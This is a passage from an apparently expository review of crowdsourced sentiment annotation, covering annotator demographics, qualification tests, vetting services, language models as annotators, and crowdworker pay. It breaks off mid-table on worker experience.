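Positive and negative labels almost never reversed, but only 19 per cent of the neutral sentences stayed neutral. More than half became positive or negative, and the rest were mixed or had no majority. Potts and colleagues attribute this to the middle of the slider, which people may have used for mixed feelings and uncertainty as well as for a lack of sentiment. The new pool of annotators may also have contributed, but this comparison cannot show how much, because the annotators and the question changed together and neither pool's demographics are known.

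A model's score on this dataset depends on who supplied the labels. By the same numbers, a model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 99 per cent against the new labels on the sentences that both sets call positive or negative, but only 70 per cent on the full set with three categories. Anyone who publishes a three-way score for this dataset could therefore report it against both sets of labels.

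When relabelled data include the annotators' demographics, the range can also cover different populations, from a representative mix to a worst case, as it did in the video study.

### Reasons not to collect demographics

One good reason some requesters have for not asking demographic questions is privacy, since a few details together can identify a person. Five age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 200 combinations, so in a pool the size of GoEmotions' many people would probably be the only one with their profile. On Mechanical Turk, each worker also had a permanent ID that requesters could use to link answers across studies. *Dealing with Disagreements* notes that the risk is greatest for sensitive work such as hate speech, where a published label may reveal an opinion the annotator would rather keep private. A label on a film review reveals much less,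 but a label on a tweet about a politician may also reveal such an opinion.

The law can also make it harder to collect annotator demographics. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. A requester generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use them. These duties still apply after names are removed if someone could work out who an annotator is. Age and gender fall under the ordinary rules, so they are easier to collect than political views, even though political views may explain more of the disagreement between annotators.

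The categories may also be too coarse to be worth collecting. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) point out that the racial categories in POPQUORN, the American dataset of offensiveness and politeness ratings, are specific to the United States. Under such categories, an Indian annotator of GoEmotions would count as "Asian", along with people from Japan and the Philippines, and the label would not indicate her native language. For a sentiment task, asking which varieties of English someone grew up with may be more useful. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want fuller reporting but caution against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data that their task does not need.

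Most of these objections apply much less to publishing totals than to releasing profiles of individuals. If a dataset maker assigns texts to annotators at random and publishes each broad group's share of the labels and its average label, anyone can use the bias formula to calculate how far the dataset's average is from that of a chosen target population. The maker can merge or omit groups that are small enough to identify someone. Totals can't be used to correct individual labels, and the maker still has to ask the demographic questions and store the answers safely.

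### Labels from language models

Many researchers now use language models as annotators. There are then no people to describe, but the labels may still be closer to some people's readings than to others'. Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now long out of date, rate the texts in POPQUORN without telling them to answer as any particular kind of person. On the five-point scale, the models' ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of White annotators, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age. However, demographics explained little of the distance, and the researchers found no consistent default persona. The results may not hold for sentiment or for newer models. A researcher can check whether they do by running the model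 on texts that people of known background have already labelled, such as the tweets and blog posts about age. Others can repeat that check only if they know what produced the labels, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model version, the prompts and the sampling settings.

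## How qualification tests work and what they do for accuracy

Papers describe how annotators were screened far more often than who they were, but most give only the entry rules. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) set out each screening step in their paper on *VADER*, a program that scores the sentiment of social media posts using a list of words with fixed scores and a few grammar rules. To make the list, they collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms, and had ten Mechanical Turk workers rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). "Okay" averaged 0.9 and "great" 3.1.

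They kept an item only if its average rating was not zero and the standard deviation of its ten ratings was below 2.5, which left about 7,500 items. This rule removes items that annotators strongly disagree about. For example, a slang term that half the annotators rated +3 and half rated −3 would have a standard deviation of about 3 and be removed.

### VADER's four checks

Workers first took a standardised college-level reading test and needed 80 per cent to continue. They then completed a training session on rating sentiment, using the same screen as the real task. To pass, they had to match the known average rating on 90 per cent of the practice items, which included words, emoticons, tweets and sentences.

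The third check continued throughout the work. Each batch of 25 items contained five gold items whose average rating and standard deviation Hutto and Gilbert already knew. If a worker's rating was more than one standard deviation from the known average on three or more of the five, Hutto and Gilbert discarded that worker's whole batch.

The last check was a bonus. Workers earned $0.25 per batch, plus another $0.25 if at least 20 of their 25 ratings fell within 1.5 standard deviations of the group's average.

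Hutto and Gilbert also asked workers to choose the rating that "most other people" would give. In pilot tests, this wording narrowed the spread of ratings considerably without significantly moving the average. The narrower spread is useful if the goal is a precise average from ten people. But a pilot can easily miss a small shift in the average, and the narrower spread does not show that people's own readings had become more alike, since they were reporting a guess about others.

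A narrower spread also makes the gold-item rule stricter, because the rule measures distance in standard deviations. If an annotator's ratings run half a point high, they are off by 0.5 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 1 point, and by about 0.7 standard deviations when it is 0.7 points.

At every stage, then, a correct answer was one close to the average of other people's answers. VADER's best-known result used the same kind of standard. The program classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral with an F1 of 0.96, while individual annotators scored 0.84, both measured against the average rating of 20 workers who had passed the same checks. The program therefore came closer to the group's average than a typical member did. If the whole group read some kinds of tweet too positively, a program would score higher for making the same error. There was also no unscreened group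 for comparison, so the result cannot show how much the checks improved the ratings.

### What the gold-item rule does

The figures below for the effect of the third check are calculated, not measured from VADER's data. The calculation assumes that ratings of each gold item follow a normal distribution and that an annotator's five ratings are independent of one another.

A typical careful annotator has a 32 per cent chance of landing more than one standard deviation from the average on any one item. With $p$ as that chance, the probability of doing so on at least three items out of five is

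$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

which comes to about 19 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for annotators whose ratings are all shifted in one direction, and adds the chance of earning the bonus. The last row assumes that three of the scale's nine points are close enough to the average to count.

| Annotator | Outside the limit on one gold item | Batches discarded | Batches earning the bonus |
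|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and careful | 32% | 19% | 89% |
| Shifted by half a standard deviation | 38% | 28% | 71% |
| Shifted by one standard deviation | 52% | 54% | 15% |
| Clicking at random | 67% | 79% | Almost none |

The rule catches most random clicking but discards nearly a fifth of the good work. It also penalises people who read every item attentively but rate the items more positively or negatively than the annotators who supplied the known averages. An annotator whose ratings are shifted by a full standard deviation loses more than half of her batches.

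Annotators have lasting habits, so the independence assumption is not quite right. If such habits account for a quarter of the variance on each item, an annotator with no leaning loses only about 10 per cent of her batches. One shifted by half a standard deviation loses about 20 per cent, and one shifted by a full standard deviation loses about 52 per cent. Under this rule, annotators in the middle therefore lose fewer batches than they would if the independence assumption held, while those furthest out lose about as many.

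The rule discards some batches but does not correct the ratings in those it keeps. When an annotator whose ratings are shifted passes the check, her other 20 ratings are as shifted as they would have been without it. The pool's average changes only because fewer of her batches are kept, which is the first of the three routes described earlier, unequal pass rates.

Hutto and Gilbert paid the bonus to at least 90 per cent of workers for most batches, which they took as a sign of high quality. This roughly agrees with the calculation, which gives 89 per cent for a typical annotator. Most workers therefore did about as well as ordinary members of a group would when compared with that group's own average, and the bonus did not require unusual care.

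### Testing comprehension and testing sentiment

A requester can test whether workers understand the job or whether they give the expected answers to sample items. DynaSent, the sentiment dataset by Potts and colleagues, used the first kind of test for the workers who wrote some of its sentences. They had to write sentences that a sentiment model would misread but other people would not. To qualify, they had to answer eight true-or-false or yes-or-no questions correctly within five attempts. Most questions were about the procedure, such as whether they would be modifying a sentence supplied to them. A few involved sentiment, but used sentences as plain as "That was awful!"

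People who interpret faint praise unusually could easily pass this test. Someone guessing blindly would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing on each attempt, though retries make the test easier for anyone who can work out which answers were wrong.

DynaSent used a different check, removing workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80 per cent of the time. This threshold is lenient. Workers chose from four options, so one clicking at random would disagree with the majority about 75 per cent of the time, which is within the limit. About one random clicker in four would exceed the limit by chance after ten sentences, and only about one in ten after a hundred. Potts and colleagues report that the procedure removed many labels that looked random. Another step probably helped. When a sentence had more than five labels, they kept those from the workers who agreed with the majority most often.

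In *Columbia MVSO Image Sentiment Dataset*, Dalmia, Liu and Chang (2016) had workers judge the sentiment that each of 11,733 photographs conveyed together with its caption. To qualify, workers had to answer two of three sample sentiment questions correctly. The researchers chose questions that required both reading the text and looking at the picture, so the test was partly an attention check. But workers also had to give the expected sentiment label, and Dalmia and colleagues do not say who decided which label was right.

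Three questions can't separate workers well. If the test offered the same six options as the real task, someone guessing at random would pass about 7 per cent of the time. An annotator who agrees with the answer key on 90 per cent of such items would pass 97 per cent of the time, and one who agrees on 75 per cent would pass 84 per cent of the time. On the eight-item test with a 70 per cent pass mark discussed earlier, the same two annotators would pass 96 and 68 per cent of the time. A longer test is better at turning away people who disagree with the key.

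### Experiments with screening and training

The most relevant experiment, by Mitra and two of the people behind VADER, Hutto and Gilbert, is in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2015). Workers did several tasks that call for judgment, including rating the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, estimating how many people were in a photograph, and picking the odd word out of five. Some workers first took a reading comprehension test. Others saw worked examples and had to label some practice items correctly before they could start. A third measure doubled workers' pay when their answer matched the majority's.

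Screening and training both improved the results, and combining them with a bonus worked best. For the tweets and the photographs, nearly all the versions that included screening or training were significantly better than those with neither. The bonus had the least effect.

Adam, who led a university class discussion of the paper, noticed two odd results. Workers admitted through an ordinary platform filter (a 95 per cent approval rate and 100 finished tasks) did slightly worse than workers admitted with no filter in all three tasks of the first experiment. Untested workers were also already 55 to 80 per cent accurate, compared with a peak of about 40 per cent in similar work a few years earlier, which left less room for tests to improve accuracy.

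Adam did not record in his notes what counted as a correct rating for a tweet, which affects how to interpret the results. If the standard was the majority's answer or an expert's, training workers on examples that reflect the same view would raise their scores even if that view was skewed. This objection applies less to the reading test because it contains no sentiment items. Its benefit for the tweet ratings suggests that some poor ratings came from people who read badly or carelessly.

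A later experiment separated the difficulty of the test from the difficulty of the job. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, had workers label photographs of cattle. In the easy task, workers looked for a balloon-like membrane that appears when a cow is about to give birth. In the hard task, they judged whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of the picture. Each task had its own qualification test, and the pass mark was eight out of ten for the easy task and five out of seven for the hard task. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers combined their answers in a vote that gave more reliable workers more weight.

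The table gives the accuracy of the combined labels. A correct label was one that matched the researchers' own.

| Workers admitted | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Those who passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Those who passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Holders of Amazon's Masters qualification | 94.4% | 52.8% |

The hard test worked best for both tasks. Compared with open access, it removed more than half of the errors on the easy task and about a third on the hard one. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests measure how diligently people answer as well as any task-specific skill, which would explain why a test for one task helped with the other. The gain Mitra and colleagues found from a reading test fits this explanation.

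The differences are less certain than the published significance tests imply (p < 0.01 for each screening test compared with open access). Those significance tests treat every image as separate evidence, but only 16 to 26 people did the work in each screened group, so one or two unusually good or bad workers could move the figures by several points. Whether one cow is mounting another is a matter of fact, so a worker who disagrees with the researchers about a cattle photograph is usually wrong. The sentiment of a film review is more open to interpretation, so the same kind of test would turn away careful readers who disagree with the researchers as well as careless ones, and excluding either group would raise the accuracy figure.

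### Approval rates, Masters and vetted pools

Platform filters take less work than tests because the platform has already collected the records. *Amazon Mechanical Turk for Subjectivity Word Sense Disambiguation* (Akkaya, Conrad and colleagues, 2010) measured what such filters add once workers have passed a test. Workers decided which meaning of a word a passage used. "Alarm", for instance, can mean a fear (a subjective sense) or a device (an objective one). The distinction matters for sentiment software because only the subjective sense expresses a feeling. To qualify, all workers had to score 90 per cent on ten sample questions, and they could try again after four hours.

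Akkaya and colleagues then offered the same 320 passages to three groups. The first was open to anyone in the United States who had passed the qualification test. The second was limited to those who also had an approval rate above 96 per cent, and the third added a requirement of more than 500 approved tasks. The groups' majority votes matched the labels in an existing expert-made dataset 88.4, 90.3 and 88.4 per cent of the time, respectively, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Always choosing the more common of each word's senses would have scored 62 per cent.

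Only 26 people took part, some in more than one group, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of a few points. It does show that people who pass a test can still work carelessly afterward. Two people in the first group and two in the second did much worse than the rest, and the worst had a kappa of 0.35 against the expert labels. These four did so few tasks that they hardly affected the majority votes. The group with the strictest filter had nobody that poor, but two mediocre workers did about a third of its tasks.

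Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, tested platform filters on sentiment labelling and on a task in which workers identify words that refer to the same thing. Requesters often require 5,000 approved tasks, but he found that workers with shorter records could also produce high-quality labels. The pattern differed between the two tasks.

Amazon's Masters qualification had a mixed record. Amazon granted it to selected workers by a method it did not publish, and charged requesters an extra 5 per cent to use them. In the cattle experiment, Masters did well on the easy task and worse than everyone else on the hard one. Trenge and Griffith (2024), in *Master Turkers*, compared 309 workers' answers to two psychological questionnaires, one on self-esteem and one on positive feelings. Such questionnaires have no right answers, so the researchers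 measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha. It shows whether one person's answers to related questions fit together, whereas Krippendorff's alpha shows whether different people agree.

On the self-esteem questionnaire, Cronbach's alpha was 0.76 for ordinary workers and 0.34 for those who said they were Masters. The gap was much smaller on the positive-feelings questionnaire (0.82 against 0.73). Half the self-esteem questions are worded in reverse, so anyone who agrees with all of them gives contradictory answers. The positive-feelings questionnaire has no reversed questions.

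That pattern suggests a problem with the comparison. Trenge and Griffith relied on workers to report whether they were Masters, and half the sample said they were. People who say yes to every question, like the bogus respondents in online polls, would have said so too, and would have lowered the Masters' consistency. They might also explain why the self-reported Masters scored higher on both questionnaires. The finding that Masters were much worse is therefore doubtful. Still, there is little evidence that the qualification was worth paying for, since two earlier studies by Rouse, which Trenge and Griffith summarise, also found no advantage for Masters.

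Private companies have also vetted workers and sold access to those who passed. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* compared workers that CloudResearch had approved, workers it had blocked, and a standard sample of Mechanical Turk workers. The approved group identified the contents of images more accurately, answered more reading questions correctly and passed more attention checks. Blocked workers scored no better than chance on several measures, and the standard sample generally scored in between. The image and reading questions had objectively right answers, so this is good evidence that vetting finds people who pay attention. The study also concludes that Mechanical Turk's approval ratings no longer controlled quality. In 2014, Peer and colleagues, whom Trenge and Griffith cite, had found that workers with high ratings gave better data.

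In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues gave the same questionnaires to three samples of workers, one before CloudResearch introduced its vetting, one shortly afterwards and one nearly a year later. The answers became more reliable and more valid, especially in the last sample. Other changes in the workforce between samples may also have contributed. Three of the five researchers, Moss, Rosenzweig and Litman, had an interest in the result, since they also wrote *Best Practices That Can Affect Data Quality on MTurk*, an article for CloudResearch's website that recommends the company's vetting. None of these studies tested whether vetted workers read sentiment as the wider public does.

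### How few workers pass a strict test

Requesters who want very consistent annotators can end up with hardly any. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Mechanical Turk workers to judge computer-written summaries of news articles. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
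|---|---|
| Started the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed its attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake in judging the sample summaries | 26 |
| Finished a further ten tasks | 12 |

In the third row, a mistake means an answer that differed from the researchers'. The last stage measured stamina more than skill, because Zhang and colleagues kept everyone who finished all ten tasks. The 14 people lost there had either never started or stopped early. The search cost $514, or about $43 per worker found.

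Nearly a third of these experienced and highly rated workers failed an instruction to select particular answers, which suggests that high approval rates don't reliably identify careful workers. Excluding those who failed raised the average Krippendorff's alpha on the qualification test from 0.25 to 0.41.

Eight of the 12 remaining workers then completed a larger job, rating how much information pairs of summaries had in common. Their alpha was 0.53. A new sample of 276 workers who had passed only the platform filter had an alpha of 0.08, barely above chance. Discarding work from those who had rushed or done very little made almost no difference. Using a statistical model to select the most reliable workers raised alpha to 0.38, but left fewer than a fifth of the sample.

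The screening was a great success by the usual measure, but when Zhang and colleagues compared 50 of the ratings with experts' judgments, they found almost no correlation. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rank correlation with the experts was 0.03 for the screened workers and 0.08 for CloudResearch's vetted workers, who had an alpha of 0.51. The 95 per cent interval for the screened workers is very wide, from −0.61 to 0.65. About ten independent items would give an interval that wide, so the true correlation could be respectable.

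The experts were an imperfect standard, with an alpha of only 0.52. They agreed among themselves about as well as the screened workers did, but there is no sign that the two groups agreed with each other. The workers had passed a test written by experts, yet they may not have shared the experts' judgment on a slightly different question. Someone using a sentiment dataset with an alpha of 0.53 and no outside comparison could not detect such a problem.

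### Film reviews as an outside yardstick

With film reviews, researchers can check annotators' ratings against the reviewer's own score, which exists independently of any annotator. Borgholt and colleagues compared those scores with ratings from crowdworkers, who had to keep passing gold items, and from three trained annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study. The trained annotators agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 versus 0.52). A single trained annotator's rating was also closer to the reviewer's score, differing by an average of 1.05 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 1.15 for a single crowdworker.

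Averaging the ratings removed the advantage, because both groups' means differed from the reviewers' ratings by 0.96 points. The two groups' means were only 0.71 points apart, so the groups agreed more closely with each other than with the reviewers.

The published errors make it possible to estimate how much of the miss the two groups had in common. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.31 points for the crowd and 1.30 for the trained annotators, and the corresponding distance between the two groups was 1.01. If $c$ and $t$ are the errors of the two means on the same review, the average of their product is

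$$\overline{ct} = \frac{1.31^2 + 1.30^2 - 1.01^2}{2} \approx 1.19$$

Random errors in one group are unrelated to those in the other, so they drop out of this product. About 70 per cent of either group's squared error remains. By this estimate, an unlimited number of such annotators would still have a root-mean-square error of about 1.09 points, not much better than the 1.31 for five crowdworkers.

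Some of the shared error comes from the reviewers, since two people can describe a film in the same terms and give it a 6 and an 8. Some comes from the annotators' shared tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. The figures do not show how much comes from each, or how an untested crowd would have done. But a qualification test based on the trained annotators' ratings would have missed all of the shared error, because a worker who made the same mistakes would have passed.

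Borgholt and colleagues asked annotators to rate how positive or negative each review was, and used the reviewer's own score as the correct answer for the gold items. This works when the labels are meant to capture what the writer thought. When they are meant to capture readers' own reactions, the nearest equivalent to the reviewer's score is a survey of the target population.

### Tests that a language model can pass

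All these tests rely on correct answers coming from people who have read the question, but a worker can now paste the text into a language model and copy the reply. In the study of news summaries, Zhang and colleagues also ran several language models on the questions they had used to check their workers. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of between 0.73 and 0.83 with the experts', while every group of crowdworkers was at or below 0.10. The intervals are again wide, but a test that selects workers by their agreement with experts would have favoured a worker who copied from a model over one who did the work. Those models are several generations old, and current ones are much more capable.

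Reading tests and most attention checks are no safer from AI, because they are text with fixed answers. The CloudResearch study included questions chosen to stump AI, and approved workers answered them more accurately than blocked workers did. Such questions go out of date quickly, since newer models may be able to answer them. Approved workers also left the survey window less often during questions whose answers were easy to look up. Better models do not make this check obsolete, because it measures behavior, but a worker can avoid it by using a second device.

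Copying is especially hard to spot in sentiment labels because a label is a single click, without the recognisable style a written answer may have. Timing can help with longer texts. Zhang and colleagues found one worker who passed their qualification test but submitted ratings faster than most people could read the articles, and removing this worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. The same check would reveal much less for tweets, which take only seconds to read.

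Some safeguards may even encourage annotators to copy labels from a language model. VADER's annotators had to guess what most people would answer, and could double their pay by matching the average. A language model trained on large amounts of human writing is well suited to guessing this. Its labels would also tend to match the gold items and agree with one another.

The error would then be systematic. If 30 per cent of a pool consulted the same model, and that model rated faint praise 0.4 points higher than the target population does, the average rating for such sentences would rise by 0.12 points. Recruiting more annotators with the same habits would not reduce this error. Agreement between annotators would probably rise too, since nearly a third of the labels would come from one source.

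Before relying on a qualification test, a requester can try its questions on a few current language models. If the models pass, the test still excludes workers who neither read the texts nor use a model, but the requester can't assume that workers who pass have read the texts themselves.

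## What fair pay changes

Requesters have three reasons to pay crowdworkers well. They may owe workers a fair wage, better pay may improve the labels, and it may attract people who would otherwise stay away. Each reason needs its own evidence. Raising pay treats workers better even if the labels stay the same, and it can lead annotators to work more carefully without making the annotator pool less skewed.

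### From a price per item to an hourly rate

Requesters usually set a price per task, so they have to convert it:

$$\text{hourly rate} = \text{price per item} \times \frac{3600}{\text{seconds per item}}$$

VADER's annotators earned $0.25 for 25 items, or one cent per item, before any bonus for staying close to the group's average. Someone who spent five seconds on each item earned $7.20 an hour, just under the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. At ten seconds the rate was $3.60, and at twenty it was $1.80.

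Ding and colleagues instead set their price from a target hourly rate. They aimed for $9.50 an hour, which Prolific then classed as good pay, and expected 30 items to take about 13 minutes, including the instructions. That comes to $2.06 for the task, or about 7 cents an item. Annotators labeled text much faster than expected, taking ten minutes on average. By these figures the rate rose to $12.35 an hour, though the researchers put it at about $13. They kept the price unchanged to avoid affecting how many people took up or finished the task.

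An average rate hides differences between annotators. Someone who needed 20 minutes for the same 30 items would have earned about $6.20 an hour.

Crowdworkers also spend time looking for tasks. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites a report that they do 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour. At that ratio, $13 an hour on the task becomes $10 an hour overall, and a requester who wants workers to earn $12 an hour for all their time has to pay $15.60 an hour on the task.

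### What crowdworkers earn

The most detailed field data come from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017). A browser extension showed workers their hourly earnings and logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25.

Low prices were only part of the reason. Workers never submitted 13 per cent of the tasks they started, perhaps because the instructions were unclear or the page was broken, and these tasks took up 32 per cent of the hours worked. Rejections mattered far less, affecting 0.6 per cent of the tasks whose outcome was known. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour for completed work, but those who paid little posted many more tasks.

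Earnings also varied by type of work. The category closest to sentiment labelling, which included rating products and reviews, had a median of $8.94 an hour. But roughly two-thirds of its tasks were video evaluations, so the figure is weak evidence of what workers earned for labelling text.

The logs are about ten years old, and they cover only people who chose to install the extension. Later estimates are higher. Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, cite an analysis of a larger dataset that put earnings at $5.70 an hour or more. In their own surveys of 4,094 American workers, people said workers could earn over $10. Respondents were estimating what a person can earn, not reporting their own earnings, which probably raised the answers. All the researchers were affiliated with CloudResearch, the worker-vetting company.

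In *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) asked Prolific workers in Britain to look up their logged earnings for one week in late 2024 or early 2025. They had earned £22 on average and reported working an average of 9.5 hours. Dividing the averages gives about £2.30 an hour, below Prolific's minimum of £6.

The two rates may be compatible. At £6 to £12 an hour, £22 is two to four hours' pay, so the reported hours may include a lot of searching and waiting. A few people may also have greatly overstated their hours, since the standard deviation was larger than the average. The true rate is uncertain, but a platform minimum applies to a task's estimated length and does not guarantee an hourly income.

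### Whose minimum wage?

Moss and colleagues found that American workers on Mechanical Turk had finances much like those of the general population. Most did not find the work stressful or the requesters abusive, and respondents said they would not give up its flexibility for less than $25 an hour. These findings complicate the picture of crowdworkers as desperate people with no alternative, and make it harder to argue that the platform is unethical in itself. But someone can value flexible work and still be underpaid for it, so the findings do not settle what requesters owe workers.

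Platforms and conferences set most of the pay standards. Besides its £6 minimum, Prolific recommended £9 to £12 an hour when Adamo and Cantarella ran their study. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to report what they paid crowdworkers. Under its code of ethics, as reproduced in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), pay should be at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country.

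Other researchers use the minimum wage in the workers' country. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of news articles in Ukrainian and three other languages, based its rates on Ukraine's minimum of $1.12 an hour. An American requester following the NeurIPS rule would have owed $7.25, more than six times as much. The choice can also affect who labels a dataset, because a low rate that workers accept in one country may attract nobody in another.

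*CrowdWorkSheets* noted in 2022 that no US regulations covered pay for crowdwork. European Union member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive can apply to crowdwork because it covers platforms that organise paid work by individuals, including online work, and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. The platform can be based outside the EU as long as people do the work inside it.

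The directive sets no minimum rate. It requires countries to presume that a person is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, though the platform can contest that presumption. An employee would be entitled to the national minimum wage, where there is one. Annotators who choose their own tasks and hours may find it hard to show that the platform controls their work. Those who remain self-employed still gain some rights, such as a written explanation when an automated system leads to a suspended account or a refused payment. These duties fall on the platform, not on a researcher who posts a task there.

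### Does better pay improve labels?

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published two Mechanical Turk experiments in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not motivate them. Paying workers by quota produced better work for less money than paying them by the piece.

Later experiments also found that pay affects how much work people do. Adamo and Cantarella had Prolific workers find emojis in a grid and randomly varied the pay for each grid. When pay was 10 per cent above what workers had said they expected, they spent about 12 per cent longer on the task. In their ordinary working week, the same increase was associated with working only 3 to 4 per cent more hours, mainly because many people did not keep track of what they were earning.

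Studies disagree on whether higher pay improves accuracy. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites one study in which higher pay improved the data, another in which quality rose and then fell, and several that found no change. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), researchers randomly assigned 800 workers to four pay schemes for a spot-the-difference puzzle. Simply paying more produced better work, as it had in their proofreading experiment. The researchers suggest that workers took more care because they had more to lose if the requester rejected their work.

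*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment in which 307 people labelled images for £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3 per cent, and clear rules in the instructions were a cheaper way to improve it. The experiment tested paying for correct answers, which is different from paying everyone a fair wage.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Proofreaders often find more errors if they keep looking, but someone who has read a film review carefully gains little by rereading it. Better pay seems most likely to improve sentiment labels by reducing careless answers, since it gives attentive annotators no reason to interpret faint praise differently.

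The only evidence here from sentiment labelling is indirect. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld paid workers $0.80 for a sentiment task that he expected to take four minutes, or $12 an hour. Three workers who publicly reviewed the task had finished much faster and earned $22 to $51 an hour, while reviewers of his other task, marking words that refer to the same thing, had earned $8 to $15. Some groups of workers still did poorly on the sentiment task, and he concludes that simply paying more will not lead to better work. But the tasks were different, and he aimed to pay $12 an hour for both, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of pay.

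### Does better pay change who takes part?

Low pay could skew a pool if some groups refuse it more often than others. In the earlier example, group A made up 80 per cent of the pool and the bias was +0.12. If this is the mix on the whole platform, and a low rate attracts half of A's members but only a quarter of B's, group A's share of the annotators rises to 89 per cent and the bias to about +0.16. A higher rate that attracts the same fraction of each group brings the bias back to +0.12. Reducing it further would require a rate that appeals more to B than to A, or that brings new people to the platform.

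In a survey reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), the lowest rate workers said they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour, with a median of $12. For studies that continue over time, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports average minimums of about $13 on Mechanical Turk, $10.50 on Prolific and $8.50 on Toloka, another crowdwork platform. These answers are hard to reconcile with the earnings data, so many people probably accept less than they say they would.

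The video study paid well, at $13 an hour, but its pool was still more skewed than Prolific's active workers. People aged 30 or under supplied 85 per cent of the first batch of labels, compared with about 67 per cent of active workers, and women supplied 79 per cent, compared with about 73 per cent. The study had no lower-paid version for comparison, so a lower rate might have produced an even more skewed pool.

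High pay might narrow a pool, because places go to whoever sees the task first. One worker in the *Incorporating Worker Perspectives* survey said extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Moss and colleagues avoided this race by sampling separately from workers with different amounts of experience. A requester can also release places at different times of day and limit how many items each person labels. Ding and colleagues gave everyone 30 items, so people who were more motivated by the pay could not label more than others.

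In the spot-the-difference experiment, the number of people who finished did not differ significantly between pay schemes (p = 0.90). But the researchers had invited each worker individually, so workers did not compete for places. The schemes could also have drawn different kinds of people in similar numbers.

No study has measured whether pay changes group differences in sentiment labels. Researchers could test this by offering the same task at two randomly assigned pay rates and comparing who accepts and how they label. Any effect that came only from a change in the gender mix would probably be small. If higher pay had cut women's share of the first batch from 79 to 50 per cent, the average rating would have moved by about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale, based on Ding and colleagues' estimate of the gender gap.

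### Two hundred hours before the better-paid work

Many requesters who pay well admit only workers with a long record of approved tasks. Kummerfeld argues that this undermines fair pay, because people must first do a lot of badly paid work to qualify. Of four posts on Amazon's blog that mentioned this filter, three used the common threshold of 5,000 approved tasks and the fourth used 10,000.

To estimate the time involved, he collected workers' accounts from Reddit. They reported taking anywhere from a month to a year to reach 5,000 tasks, with a median of 2.25 months. He assumed 20 hours of work a week, which gives almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds per task. (His abstract calls this full-time effort, but 20 hours a week is half-time.)

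A few forum posts are weak evidence, but the logs collected by Hara and colleagues support the estimate. The average submitted task took 117 seconds, so 5,000 tasks would take about 160 hours, or nearly 240 with a proportional share of the time lost on unsubmitted tasks. For 200 hours of work, a worker would earn $400 at $2 an hour and $1,450 at the federal minimum wage.

In the same logs, tasks open only to workers with a certain number of approved tasks paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all tasks. Workers who met the requirement had access to better pay, but most of it was still below the minimum wage.

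Kummerfeld then tested whether the requirement improves the work. He divided workers into 15 groups by approval rate and number of approved tasks, with about 15 people per group for each of his two tasks. The sentiment task closely followed the original procedure for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. He counted workers as good if their ratings differed from the original labels by less than 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two students in his lab had average differences of 0.09 and 0.11.

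Workers with approval rates below 99 per cent did consistently worse on both tasks. Among those above 99 per cent, performance on the word-marking task rose with experience. Performance on the sentiment task followed a U shape, with some less experienced workers also doing well. Kummerfeld concludes that requesters could lower the experience requirement to 2,500 tasks, and sometimes further, without losing much quality.

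The groups were too small to show the exact pattern. If 9 of 15 workers do well, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, so the U shape could be due to chance. His standard also came from an earlier pool of annotators, whose labels may be biased.

### Who remains after the entry requirements

Requiring workers to have done 5,000 tasks excludes most of the workforce. Moss and colleagues counted 43,274 people in the United States who had completed at least one task in October or November 2019 and sorted them by experience.

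| Tasks completed | Share of US workers |
|---|---|
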